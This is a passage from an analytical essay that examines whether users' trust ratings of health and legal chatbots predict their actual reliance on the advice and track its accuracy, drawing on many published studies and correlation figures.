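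The views can classify the same event differently. Suppose the woman with chest pain is having a heart attack and had already decided to stay at home when the chatbot wrongly reassured her. Under the traditional view, this is over-reliance, because her final decision matches wrong advice. Under the appropriateness view, it is excluded, because the advice did not change her decision. Under the dominance view, it is "detrimental reliance". Excluding such cases makes it easier to identify the effect of advice, but in medicine it can hide harm. If the woman had been unsure of her initial decision and the chatbot's agreement convinced her to stay at home, the advice harmed her in a way that RSR cannot detect.

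Studies can also use the same name for measures they calculate differently. The review defines over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that users change because of wrong advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For group A, this gives 12/60, or 20%. Dividing by only the 20 disagreements in which the assistant was wrong gives 60%. A hospital comparing two published over-reliance rates would need to check which denominator each one uses.

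In Raees and Papangelis's review, the most common behavioural measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight measured switching, which on its own cannot show whether reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not yet agreed on a metric.

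The participants and tasks also limit how well the studies apply to medical and legal assistants. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which is not necessarily a weakness for research on patients, since most of them are novices too. The bigger problem is that many tasks were irrelevant to the participants, such as classifying birds or judging hotel reviews. Only three studies involved medical diagnosis or drug prescription, and none involved legal advice, although one asked people to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

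### Checking, clicking and looking

What people do before they decide also shows how much they rely on the assistant. Someone who looks up a drug interaction or phones a pharmacist relies less on the assistant than someone who takes the pill right away, even if both follow the advice. Researchers can record some of these checks. In an experiment on warm chatbots, for example, they logged the web pages participants visited.

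*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who made more use of the evidence underlying an AI's advice reported relying on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. An explanation comes from the same system as the advice, so reading it is a weaker check than reading the evidence. A log that counted both as verification would treat two different habits as one.

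Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded behaviour in much finer detail in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They asked 77 participants to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of it influenced the participants' final work. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying and pasting, and pauses of three seconds or more.

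Participants who relied too heavily on the chatbot often skipped the task instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some over-reliant participants hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. Similarly, a patient who asks a medical chatbot "Are you sure?" may look careful in a log, even though she has only asked the chatbot to check its own answer.

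These patterns may not carry over to health advice, because a person deciding whether to call an ambulance, for example, has nothing to copy and paste. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so some of the reliance they recorded was a response to these conditions.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for physical signs of trust in a laboratory study, *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*. Forty participants each read 12 answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and the others generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the answers carried a label attributing them to human professionals and half carried an AI label, regardless of their actual source. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a 13-item questionnaire, while instruments recorded their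 eye movements, pupil size, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature.

The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict the trust ratings, testing each model on a participant whose data it had not seen. The best model, which used only eye-tracking data, classified trust as high or low with 73% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that combined the eye and body data explained 35% of the variation in the trust scores. A third model identified with 65% accuracy whether a human or an AI had written the text. No single measure of heart activity, skin conductance or skin temperature correlated significantly with trust.

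These results are modest. Participants did not have to decide anything, so the eye-tracking data predicted their questionnaire ratings, not whether they would rely on the advice. Some of the signal may even have come from filling in the questionnaire, because people who gave lower ratings moved their eyes around the rating area more. The researchers had also screened the AI-generated texts for harmful content, so the study cannot show whether people's eyes or bodies react differently to dangerous advice.

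Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues warn that attention, physical arousal and noise can affect them. They interpret higher skin temperature as a sign of stress in one part of their paper and of lower stress in another. Signals from a patient in pain would be even harder to interpret, because her heart might race whatever she thought of the chatbot.

### The limits of staged decisions

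Behavioural measures avoid some of the problems of questionnaires, but many experiments that use them are artificial in other ways. Many are vignette studies, in which participants, like those in the TAIGHA study, decide about short written cases and have nothing of their own at stake. In the hotel-review experiment, participants received a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each correct answer, so following wrong advice cost them 12 cents.

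The low stakes of an experiment probably change how carefully people check advice. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the effort of thinking against the benefit of being right, and over-rely less when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. A participant who accepts a chatbot's answer about a stranger's rash may just want to finish the survey, but might spend an hour checking if the rash were on her baby. In that case, the experiment would exaggerate over-reliance. Fear or urgency could instead leave a real patient less able to check, which a vignette wouldn't show.

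The judge-advisor design itself alters behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it, and that answering first may reduce over-reliance. They say this could explain the low RAIR in their own experiment. They therefore call their measure an approximation of real behaviour, and suggest predicting the first answer instead, using a model built from the decisions of people who had no advice, though this too would be an approximation. The problem matters for medical chatbots because many people who ask about a symptom have no first answer to stick to.

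Experiments also tend to include more errors than the assistant would normally make, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was wrong in half of them. Participants who noticed how often it was wrong had good reason to become suspicious. A patient whose chatbot has been right 50 times in a row has much less reason to question its next answer.

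For these reasons, a health service should not assume that its patients will follow wrong advice at the rate measured in an experiment. Comparing two versions of an assistant within one experiment is safer. If both are tested with the same participants, cases and error rate, and RSR is much lower with one of them, the artificial setting is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

The formulas also need a right answer, and some questions do not have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that there may be no single correct answer to a request for personal or moral advice. Legal advice is often partly personal. The deadline for responding to an eviction notice is a fact, but whether to settle with a landlord or go to court depends on how much the tenant values certainty, money and avoiding conflict. Researchers could calculate a switch rate for that decision but not a meaningful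 RAIR or RSR.

Even a real decision with serious consequences can be hard to interpret, because people sometimes follow advice for lack of an alternative. If a tenant plans to fight an eviction but drops the plan after a chatbot advises him to settle, his decision counts as a switch, even if he doubted the advice and followed it because he could not afford a lawyer. A researcher could begin to identify such cases by asking him what else he could have done, and by checking whether tenants with access to free legal help switch as often.

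## Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

The argument's second premise is that trust scores predict reliance. For health advice, the most direct test is Kopka and colleagues' validation experiment for TAIGHA. Of the 385 participants, 146 disagreed with the AI at first and so could switch to its answer. The researchers checked whether those who switched gave higher trust ratings.

### What a correlation of 0.35 means

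| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA, trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TAIGHA, distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Trust in Automated Systems Survey | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to Trust Scale | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The Propensity to Trust Scale covers a person's general tendency to trust technology, whatever the system.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is shared with the other. For TAIGHA's trust items and switching, this is 0.35², or about 12%. The other 88% of the variation in switching reflects other influences or chance.

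If half of all participants switched, a correlation of 0.35 between trust and switching would mean that roughly 67 in every 100 people in the high-trust half switched, compared with 33 in every 100 in the low-trust half. The real gap is probably a little smaller, perhaps 64 against 36, because sorting people into halves ignores differences in trust within each half.

A developer could use this difference to guess which users are more likely to act on advice, but the guess would often be wrong. A hospital that assumed patients with high trust scores would follow advice to call an ambulance would be wrong about a third of the time.

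Kopka and colleagues counted a switch whether or not the advice was right, so the correlation is evidence that people who trust advice more tend to follow it, but it does not show whether following it was wise.

Participants also rated their trust after their final choice, which makes the ratings weaker evidence that trust predicts behaviour. Some of the 0.35 may come from people adjusting their ratings to fit their decisions. Someone who has just changed her answer from "see a doctor" to "care for it at home" has a reason to report feeling comfortable with the advice, because otherwise she would have to question why she took it. Asking about trust between the advice and the final choice would avoid this, although the question might itself make people think harder about the choice.

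Distrust was less strongly correlated with behaviour, sharing less than 4% of its variation with switching. In the four-item short form of TAIGHA, the correlation between distrust and switching was −0.14. With 146 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.02, so there may be no correlation. A clinic that used the short form to find patients likely to reject good advice would learn very little from their distrust scores.

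### Whether the new scale predicts better than the old one

Kopka and colleagues conclude that TAIGHA has a stronger association with reliance than the older general survey. The correlations are 0.35 and 0.24, a gap of 0.11. Gaps of this size can easily arise by chance, but comparing the two intervals in the table is a poor way to check, because the same people completed both questionnaires. Williams's test is designed for this situation:

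t = (r₁ − r₂) √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₃) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₃)³) ]

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scales' correlations with switching, m is the average of r₁ and r₂, r₃ is the correlation between the scales, and n is the number of people. Across all 385 participants, r₃ was 0.67. If it was the same among the 146 who could switch, t is about 1.7 and p is about 0.09. This means that if the two scales predicted switching equally well, about nine in every hundred studies of this size would still show a gap at least this large.

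TAIGHA may well be the better predictor, but this experiment does not establish it. If the true correlations match those in the table, a study would need about 380 people who initially disagreed with the AI for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. The evidence that TAIGHA predicts behaviour better than the Propensity to Trust Scale is much stronger, with the same test giving a t of about 3.7 and a p below 0.001. Asking people about the advice in front of them therefore predicts their behaviour better than asking about technology in general.

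### Evidence from other automated systems

Researchers have studied trust and reliance for much longer in people who work with automation, such as warning systems and navigation aids, than in people who use AI assistants. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, drew on ten publications to collect 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their observed dependence on a system, meaning that they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If half the people had high trust and half depended on the system, a correlation of this size would mean that about 58% of the high-trust half depended on it, compared with 42% of the low-trust half.

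The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Small samples explain some of this spread, since the 0.71 and a correlation of −0.16 both come from one publication with six participants. They don't explain the low average, because weighting each correlation in Patton's list by its number of participants gives about 0.17. The true figure could be slightly lower, because one publication reported a significant correlation with one kind of dependence but gave no number for a non-significant correlation with another.

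In a later journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) describe the correlation between trust and dependence across people as "quite low". They also found that in experiments that varied automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A developer who fixed a system's errors might therefore raise its trust score much more than users' dependence on it.

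Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a considerably stronger link. They asked students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions over 40 trials, with help from a decision aid that sometimes recommended the wrong turn. At the end, the students rated how much they trusted the aid. In the first experiment, with 72 students, these ratings correlated at 0.45 with how often the students followed the aid. Patton's average already includes this result, because the team had published it earlier. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.59 among students who saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation and 0.67 among those who did not.

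Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The second experiment was also small, with 56 students in two groups. For a group of 28, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.28 to 0.79. The students also saw a score after every trial, so they had 40 chances to learn how good the aid was and to bring their trust and behaviour into line with each other. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck gets one answer and may not find out for months whether it was right.

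Other researchers have found no link. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their ratings on the older trust survey after each trial predicted how long the automation was on, how often they started it themselves or how often they accepted a prompt. They did accept prompts more often when their workload was high, and they were more willing to hand over target tracking than communications.

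Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but their sample was too small to show that questionnaire scores and behaviour are unrelated. With 17 people, a correlation across individuals has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one in the TAIGHA experiment.

Patton's 0.15 makes it less likely that the modest result for TAIGHA is peculiar to that questionnaire. It is not a reliable estimate for medical chatbots, however, because monitoring a machine at work differs in too many ways from asking about a symptom at home.

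Better evidence is scarce because few researchers record both trust and behaviour. Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 experiments because all of them measured behaviour, but only five used a trust-in-automation scale and four measured perceived trust, so at most nine could have compared trust with behaviour. Studies of human-like agents usually leave out behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of how an agent's uncanny appearance affects trust. Most used subjective measures of trust, and most used still images or hypothetical scenarios, which give participants little chance to rely on an agent.

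### Why group averages give higher correlations

Some published correlations between trust and reliance are far higher than any of these. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switch rate. These figures measure something different from TAIGHA's 0.35, so the gap does not show that TAIGHA is a poor questionnaire.

In that study, users repeatedly reported their trust while working with an AI. The researchers pooled all users' interactions in each task, grouped them by the user's most recently reported trust level, and calculated a switch rate for each level. They then correlated the levels with the rates. This averaging removes most of the differences between individual decisions.

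An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose users make 100 decisions at each level of trust from 1 to 5, and switch to the AI's answer this often:

| Trust level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in 100 decisions | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The correlation is 1 across the five averages but only 0.28 across the 500 separate decisions, because 30 of the decisions at the highest level of trust were refusals and 30 at the lowest were switches. The averages could help a health service forecast how many of its next thousand users will follow advice, as long as the assistant and the users stay much the same. For a doctor who wants to know whether one particular patient will go to hospital, the relevant correlation is closer to 0.28.

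*Adjust for Trust* measured users' trust before each decision, while the TAIGHA experiment measured it afterwards. This makes it harder to argue that users were only justifying what they had done. However, trust also correlated with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78), so at higher levels of trust users followed more of the wrong advice too.

### Why people rely on what they do not trust

People can rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students said they trusted teaching staff more than AI but turned to AI more often. They worried about looking incompetent in front of staff, whereas a chatbot was private and always available. One student thought AI was terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, saying,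 "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust may not determine reliance in education. Eight interviews are weak evidence for that, especially because the researchers asked about reliance rather than observing it. The finding also compares two sources of help, AI and staff, so trust in AI could still correlate positively with reliance on it across users. Every student might use AI more than they consult staff, while the students who trust AI most still use it most.

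The students' reasons are the more useful part of the interviews. Privacy and convenience probably matter at least as much in medicine. A man with a rash on his genitals may think his doctor is far more reliable than a chatbot, but still ask the chatbot and do what it suggests to avoid undressing in front of someone. He would have a low trust score despite relying heavily on the chatbot.

In her own experiments, Patton found that participants used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in their own ability. A nurse and a bus driver might both rate their trust in a chatbot's advice about a drug dose at 4 out of 5. The driver is much more likely to accept a dose that looks odd, because the nurse is sure of her own judgement and he has none to rely on. A team could improve its forecasts by also asking users how confident they are in their own answer.

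Other influences change behaviour without changing trust, or the reverse. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that people may trust a less reliable system less but comply with it just as much, and that a high workload may make people comply more without trusting more. For example, a father who has been awake for three nights with a feverish baby may follow a chatbot's advice because he is too tired to look for anything better. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human, but their trust in its advice during the task depended on the quality of that advice.

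### Intentions, reports and actions

Many studies that seem to link trust with reliance never observe reliance. *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising an autonomous system, measured both by survey. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.63 more points of reported reliance. This finding is weaker than it looks because the same person gave both answers, and someone who tends to choose high numbers will report high trust and high reliance however she uses the system.

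People can fail to act on an intention for reasons unrelated to trust. A woman may sincerely answer that she would follow advice to see a doctor within two days, and then find that the first free appointment is in three weeks.

Asking people what they did is better than asking what they would do, but it still depends on their memory and honesty. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they look for health information online. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for this, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 that they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Trust varied little between these types of source, so a trust score would not have revealed the differences in reported behaviour.

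These answers cannot show how many people changed their plans, since some may have followed advice to do what they already intended. People may also forget advice they ignored, or may not like to admit failing to check something important.

Verí pooled three AI literacy studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI skills with their test scores. The correlation was just 0.055, so the ratings barely predicted the scores. All three studies came from one research programme, and none concerned trust. Still, people who misjudge how well they understand AI may also misjudge how critically they use it.

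The switches in the TAIGHA experiment fall somewhere between intention and action. The researchers observed them directly instead of relying on participants' memory, but choosing "emergency care" on a screen does not require anyone to find a babysitter or pay for a taxi. Kopka and colleagues call for trials in which patients act on AI advice in real care, to test whether the scale also predicts what they do.

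### How the measurements weaken the link

Defenders of trust scores can reasonably argue that correlations like 0.35 understate the influence of trust, partly because a yes-or-no outcome lowers correlations. Suppose that people's inclination to follow advice varies in strength, and that they switch when it passes some threshold. Recording only whether they switched treats a person who barely changed her mind the same as one who was certain. If inclinations are normally distributed and half of the people switch, the recorded correlation will be about 80% of the correlation between trust scores and the inclination itself, so 0.35 would correspond to 0.44. If only a fifth switch, it would correspond to 0.50.

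A single decision is also a noisy sign of how a person generally behaves. A patient who usually does what a chatbot recommends may ignore it once because her sister had the same symptom and it turned out to be nothing. Averaging over several decisions reduces this noise. If trust has a correlation of r with each decision, and any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of q with each other, then the correlation between trust and the average of k decisions is:

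r × √[ k / (1 + (k − 1)q) ]

With r at 0.35, q at an invented value of 0.3 and ten decisions, the formula gives 0.58. It suits measures of a person's general trust in an assistant better than it suits TAIGHA, which concerns one piece of advice, but it may help explain why Pharmer and colleagues found stronger links over 40 trials. However, more observations don't guarantee a stronger link. Ranes and colleagues followed each of their aviators through four trials and found no link.

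An attitude also predicts behaviour better when it is as specific as the behaviour, which social psychologists call the principle of compatibility. Someone's opinion of a particular antibiotic is a better guide to whether he will take it than his opinion of doctors in general. The TAIGHA results fit this pattern. The correlation with switching was 0.07 for trust in technology in general, 0.24 for the survey about a system and 0.35 for trust in the advice itself, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

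Finally, the participants gave rather similar ratings. Average answers to TAIGHA's five trust items ranged from 3.55 to 3.78 out of 5, and Kopka and colleagues warn that ratings this high may make it hard to distinguish high trust from very high trust. When most people choose 4, their ratings explain little about why some switched and others did not. Random error in the questionnaire is a much smaller problem, because TAIGHA's internal consistency is so high that correcting for this error would raise the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.36.

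These points make it likely that trust influences reliance, perhaps substantially. Patton cites several studies in which trust helped explain why people depend more on automation when it is more reliable. So the premise is true in a weak form, in that people who trust advice more are usually somewhat more likely to follow it.

The corrections are less helpful to someone deciding whether to deploy an assistant. They estimate how strongly trust would predict behaviour if behaviour were measured perfectly and unaffected by chance or circumstance. A hospital's patients each make one decision on one evening, and a sister's story or the price of a taxi may matter more to that decision than the trust they reported. Kopka and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers measure behaviour alongside trust whenever they can. If an assistant advises people whether to seek care, a hospital could ask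 patients, before they see the advice, what they plan to do. It could then, with their consent, check its records to see who came in.

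## Whether trust ratings separate good medical advice from bad

People who trust advice more are somewhat more likely to follow it, which helps them only if they trust good advice more than bad. The argument's third premise is that they do, and testing it requires someone who can tell whether the advice is correct. Doctors can do this for many medical questions, so researchers can ask lay people how much they trust a set of answers and compare their ratings with doctors' ratings of the same answers' accuracy.

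### Answers that doctors had judged

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made this comparison in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in the journal NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer medical questions, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

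They then ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. In the one most relevant to the premise, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 90, with 30 of each kind.

| Average rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | HealthTap doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| The response is valid (share answering yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
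| The response is complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| I would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored only 0.20 points higher on trust than low-accuracy ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The difference in perceived validity was not significant either (p = 0.12). Intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the three kinds of answer.

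All four ratings were slightly higher for the more accurate AI answers, so participants may have noticed some difference, but the ratings carry at most a little information about accuracy. The trust gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen high-accuracy answer would get a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen low-accuracy one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

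The effect on an overall trust score would be smaller still. Suppose one assistant gives high-accuracy answers 90% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. With the ratings in the table, their trust scores would be 4.24 and 4.20. A health service would need more than 8,000 ratings of each assistant to detect that difference reliably, even though the second gives three times as many poor answers.

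The study may understate how well people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. A physician's "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, but an answer with three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" counted as low-accuracy, so some low-accuracy answers may have been fairly good. The four physicians also knew they were judging AI answers. Other physicians, who didn't know the source of the answers they judged, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. If the original four were too harsh, some of the low-accuracy answers were sound, and people were right to trust them.

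The comparison with doctors is weaker because HealthTap's doctors were typing short replies on a forum, which participants found harder to understand than the AI's answers. In one reply about taping fingers, a doctor warned that the tape should not be "too tight are be too sticky". Low ratings for such replies don't show how people would rate a doctor in person.

Shekar and colleagues also did not observe whether participants acted on any advice. They told participants to imagine they had asked their own doctor the question, then asked whether they would follow the advice, so the answers do not measure an intention to follow a chatbot's advice. None of the participants had the symptoms or had asked the question themselves.

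Lay ratings are not obviously more informative for current models, which are much stronger than GPT-3. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and ten lay people rated them for trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT ahead on most measures, while the lay people rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

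This comparison of systems resembles a deployment decision more than the GPT-3 experiment does, but ten raters are far too few to settle the question. Lay trust rose with physician-rated accuracy for Gemini's answers, but five physician ratings, three lay ratings and three models give 45 possible correlations, and about two of them would look significant by chance.

### Errors that people notice

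Some wrong advice does get much lower trust ratings. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. The answers varied in accuracy, in tone (confident or tentative) and in whether they included a disclaimer. Inaccurate answers scored 2.0 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.1). That gap is a third of the scale, compared with a twentieth in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

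The two studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of error. GPT-3's mistakes were unintended, while Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write some inaccurate answers on purpose, and some of those are crude. One advises a person with worsening heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn is never dangerous, and 77% of participants disagreed that this was accurate. Another attributes a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration and recommends rest and water. Only 42% disagreed that this answer was accurate, and 36% agreed.

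The apparent absurdity of the advice seems to explain Denecke and Gabarron's results better than the seriousness of the condition. They suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily when a condition is widely known to be dangerous, but this does not fit their figures well, because only 42% disagreed with the inaccurate advice about chest pain. An assistant that has passed any testing should rarely give advice as poor as the heartburn answer, so its remaining errors will probably resemble the one about eye strain.

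The study is a survey rather than a controlled experiment, which limits what can be concluded from its numbers. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them, and every participant saw the answers in the same order. Because only five answers were inaccurate, the narrow confidence interval applies far better to those five than to wrong medical advice in general. It is also unclear which question supplied the trust rating, since the four statements participants rated were about accuracy, confidence, following the advice and seeking a second opinion.

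The design does not allow a proper estimate of the effects of tone and disclaimers, but the published averages give a rough idea. Among the ten accurate answers, willingness to follow the advice averaged 5.10 for those with confident wording and 5.16 for those with tentative wording. Participants barely noticed the difference in wording, rating how confident the answers sounded at 5.39 and 5.33 respectively. They rated the five inaccurate answers much less confident, at 4.05, although three had confident wording. Participants who disliked an answer may have marked it down on every measure.

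Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for answers without one. A disclaimer that an AI cannot replace a doctor doesn't help a patient tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Advice that fits expectations

People who cannot check an answer can still compare it with what they already believe. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,502 US adults to test how much this matters. Each participant read conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice about lowering cholesterol and about chest discomfort. All the advice was accurate, but only half of the participants saw advice that matched common expectations.

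The intuitive advice scored 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. In the chest scenario, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once. The counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

The participants' scepticism about the reflux advice may have been sensible. A lay person cannot confirm that those details make a heart attack unlikely, and an unnecessary trip to hospital usually does less harm than a missed heart attack. Still, two pieces of accurate advice received ratings half a point apart. A developer who tuned an assistant to raise such ratings could succeed by having it send everyone with chest discomfort to hospital, which would crowd emergency departments with patients who only have reflux.

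The opposite error can also fit expectations. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. When the description of a borderline case included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation were nearly 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Suppose the woman with chest pain tells a chatbot that her husband blames the curry they had for dinner, and it advises her to wait. That advice fits her husband's explanation and her own hopes, so she may well find it more credible than a correct instruction to call an ambulance. This is a prediction based on the two results together, since Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the system's recommendations and did not measure trust in them.

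### Different scores for the same advice

Trust ratings can also change when the advice does not. Landrum and colleagues told each participant that the advice came from either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated its credibility at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT.

The researchers conclude that the content of a message matters more than its source. This is true of their other main question, whether the fictional patient should take the advice, where intuitiveness accounted for about 5% of the variation and source for 1%, with other factors held constant. For credibility, each accounted for about 3%. The source might matter less in everyday use, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly name it, and ordinary users may pay less attention to it.

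Source labels had a similar effect on two other sets of AI-written answers. In the eye-tracking laboratory study by Sun and colleagues, AI-written health information scored 4.07 out of 5 for trust when it was labeled as coming from a human professional and 3.87 when it was labeled as coming from an AI. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, high-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 when participants believed a doctor had written them and 4.10 when they believed an AI had. This difference was more than twice as large as the difference between high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers. The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers, so people may have been combining the label with a faint sense of quality.

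Warnings can also lower trust scores. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people. Some participants read cards explaining the risks of language models, while a comparison group saw only a generic disclaimer. Everyone then viewed the same five prepared conversations about health. Those who had read the cards reported 0.45 standard deviations less trust, and the reduction was larger when the cards were specifically about health.

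That reduction may have been good, because participants who understood language models less had reported trusting them more. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants' decisions improved. A health service could find that an assistant with an honest explanation of its risks gets a lower trust score than an identical assistant with one line of small print. The score would also depend on who answered the survey, and might rise if the service reached more people who knew little about AI.

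### What users can and cannot see

These results make more sense given that a lay reader can seldom tell whether an answer is correct. She has to judge it by whether it is clear, sounds fluent, seems to cover everything she asked, cites anything and agrees with what she expected.

In the GPT-3 experiments, an answer's visible features were almost no guide to its accuracy. High-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers were about equally easy to understand, at 4.58 and 4.48 out of 5. A computer analysis found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty among the high-accuracy AI answers, the low-accuracy ones and the doctors' replies. When participants in one experiment guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, they were right about half the time.

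Completeness is especially hard to judge, because a reader cannot see what an answer leaves out. A chatbot's answer might list six sensible ways to relieve a headache and seem thorough, yet omit the symptom that should send the reader to hospital. Too much content can also be a problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models advise patients on seeking care, includes a response to a dizzy user that contains relevant medical information but puts the most important step, a question about the symptoms, at the end. A reader might still rate that response as fully complete.

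Laypeople and experts can judge a chatbot's medical answers very differently when the question leaves out information. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a study in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT deliberately incomplete questions, like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Experts and non-experts agreed about only 34% of the 94 answers.

Citations can also mislead people, because a wrong answer can come with one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians whose work involved assessing skin conditions. With a supporting citation, the share of correct advice they adopted rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, fell from about 1.0 to 0.35. They also went from tending to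 reject advice to tending to accept it. If citations can mislead physicians this much, patients have little chance of using them to judge an answer, and a warm manner or a human face may be no better guide.

### Patients and chatbots together

Users also cannot see how the answer would have changed if they had described their symptoms differently. Bean and colleagues studied this problem in a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public, ten medical scenarios, three language models and a control group. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Only 43% of these people made the right decision about what to do next, such as going to an emergency department or staying at home, according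 to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026).

In one example, two people described the same dangerous condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model recommended going to hospital immediately. The other did not use that phrase, and the model recommended aspirin and staying at home. Bean explained that people do not know what to tell the model, whereas doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

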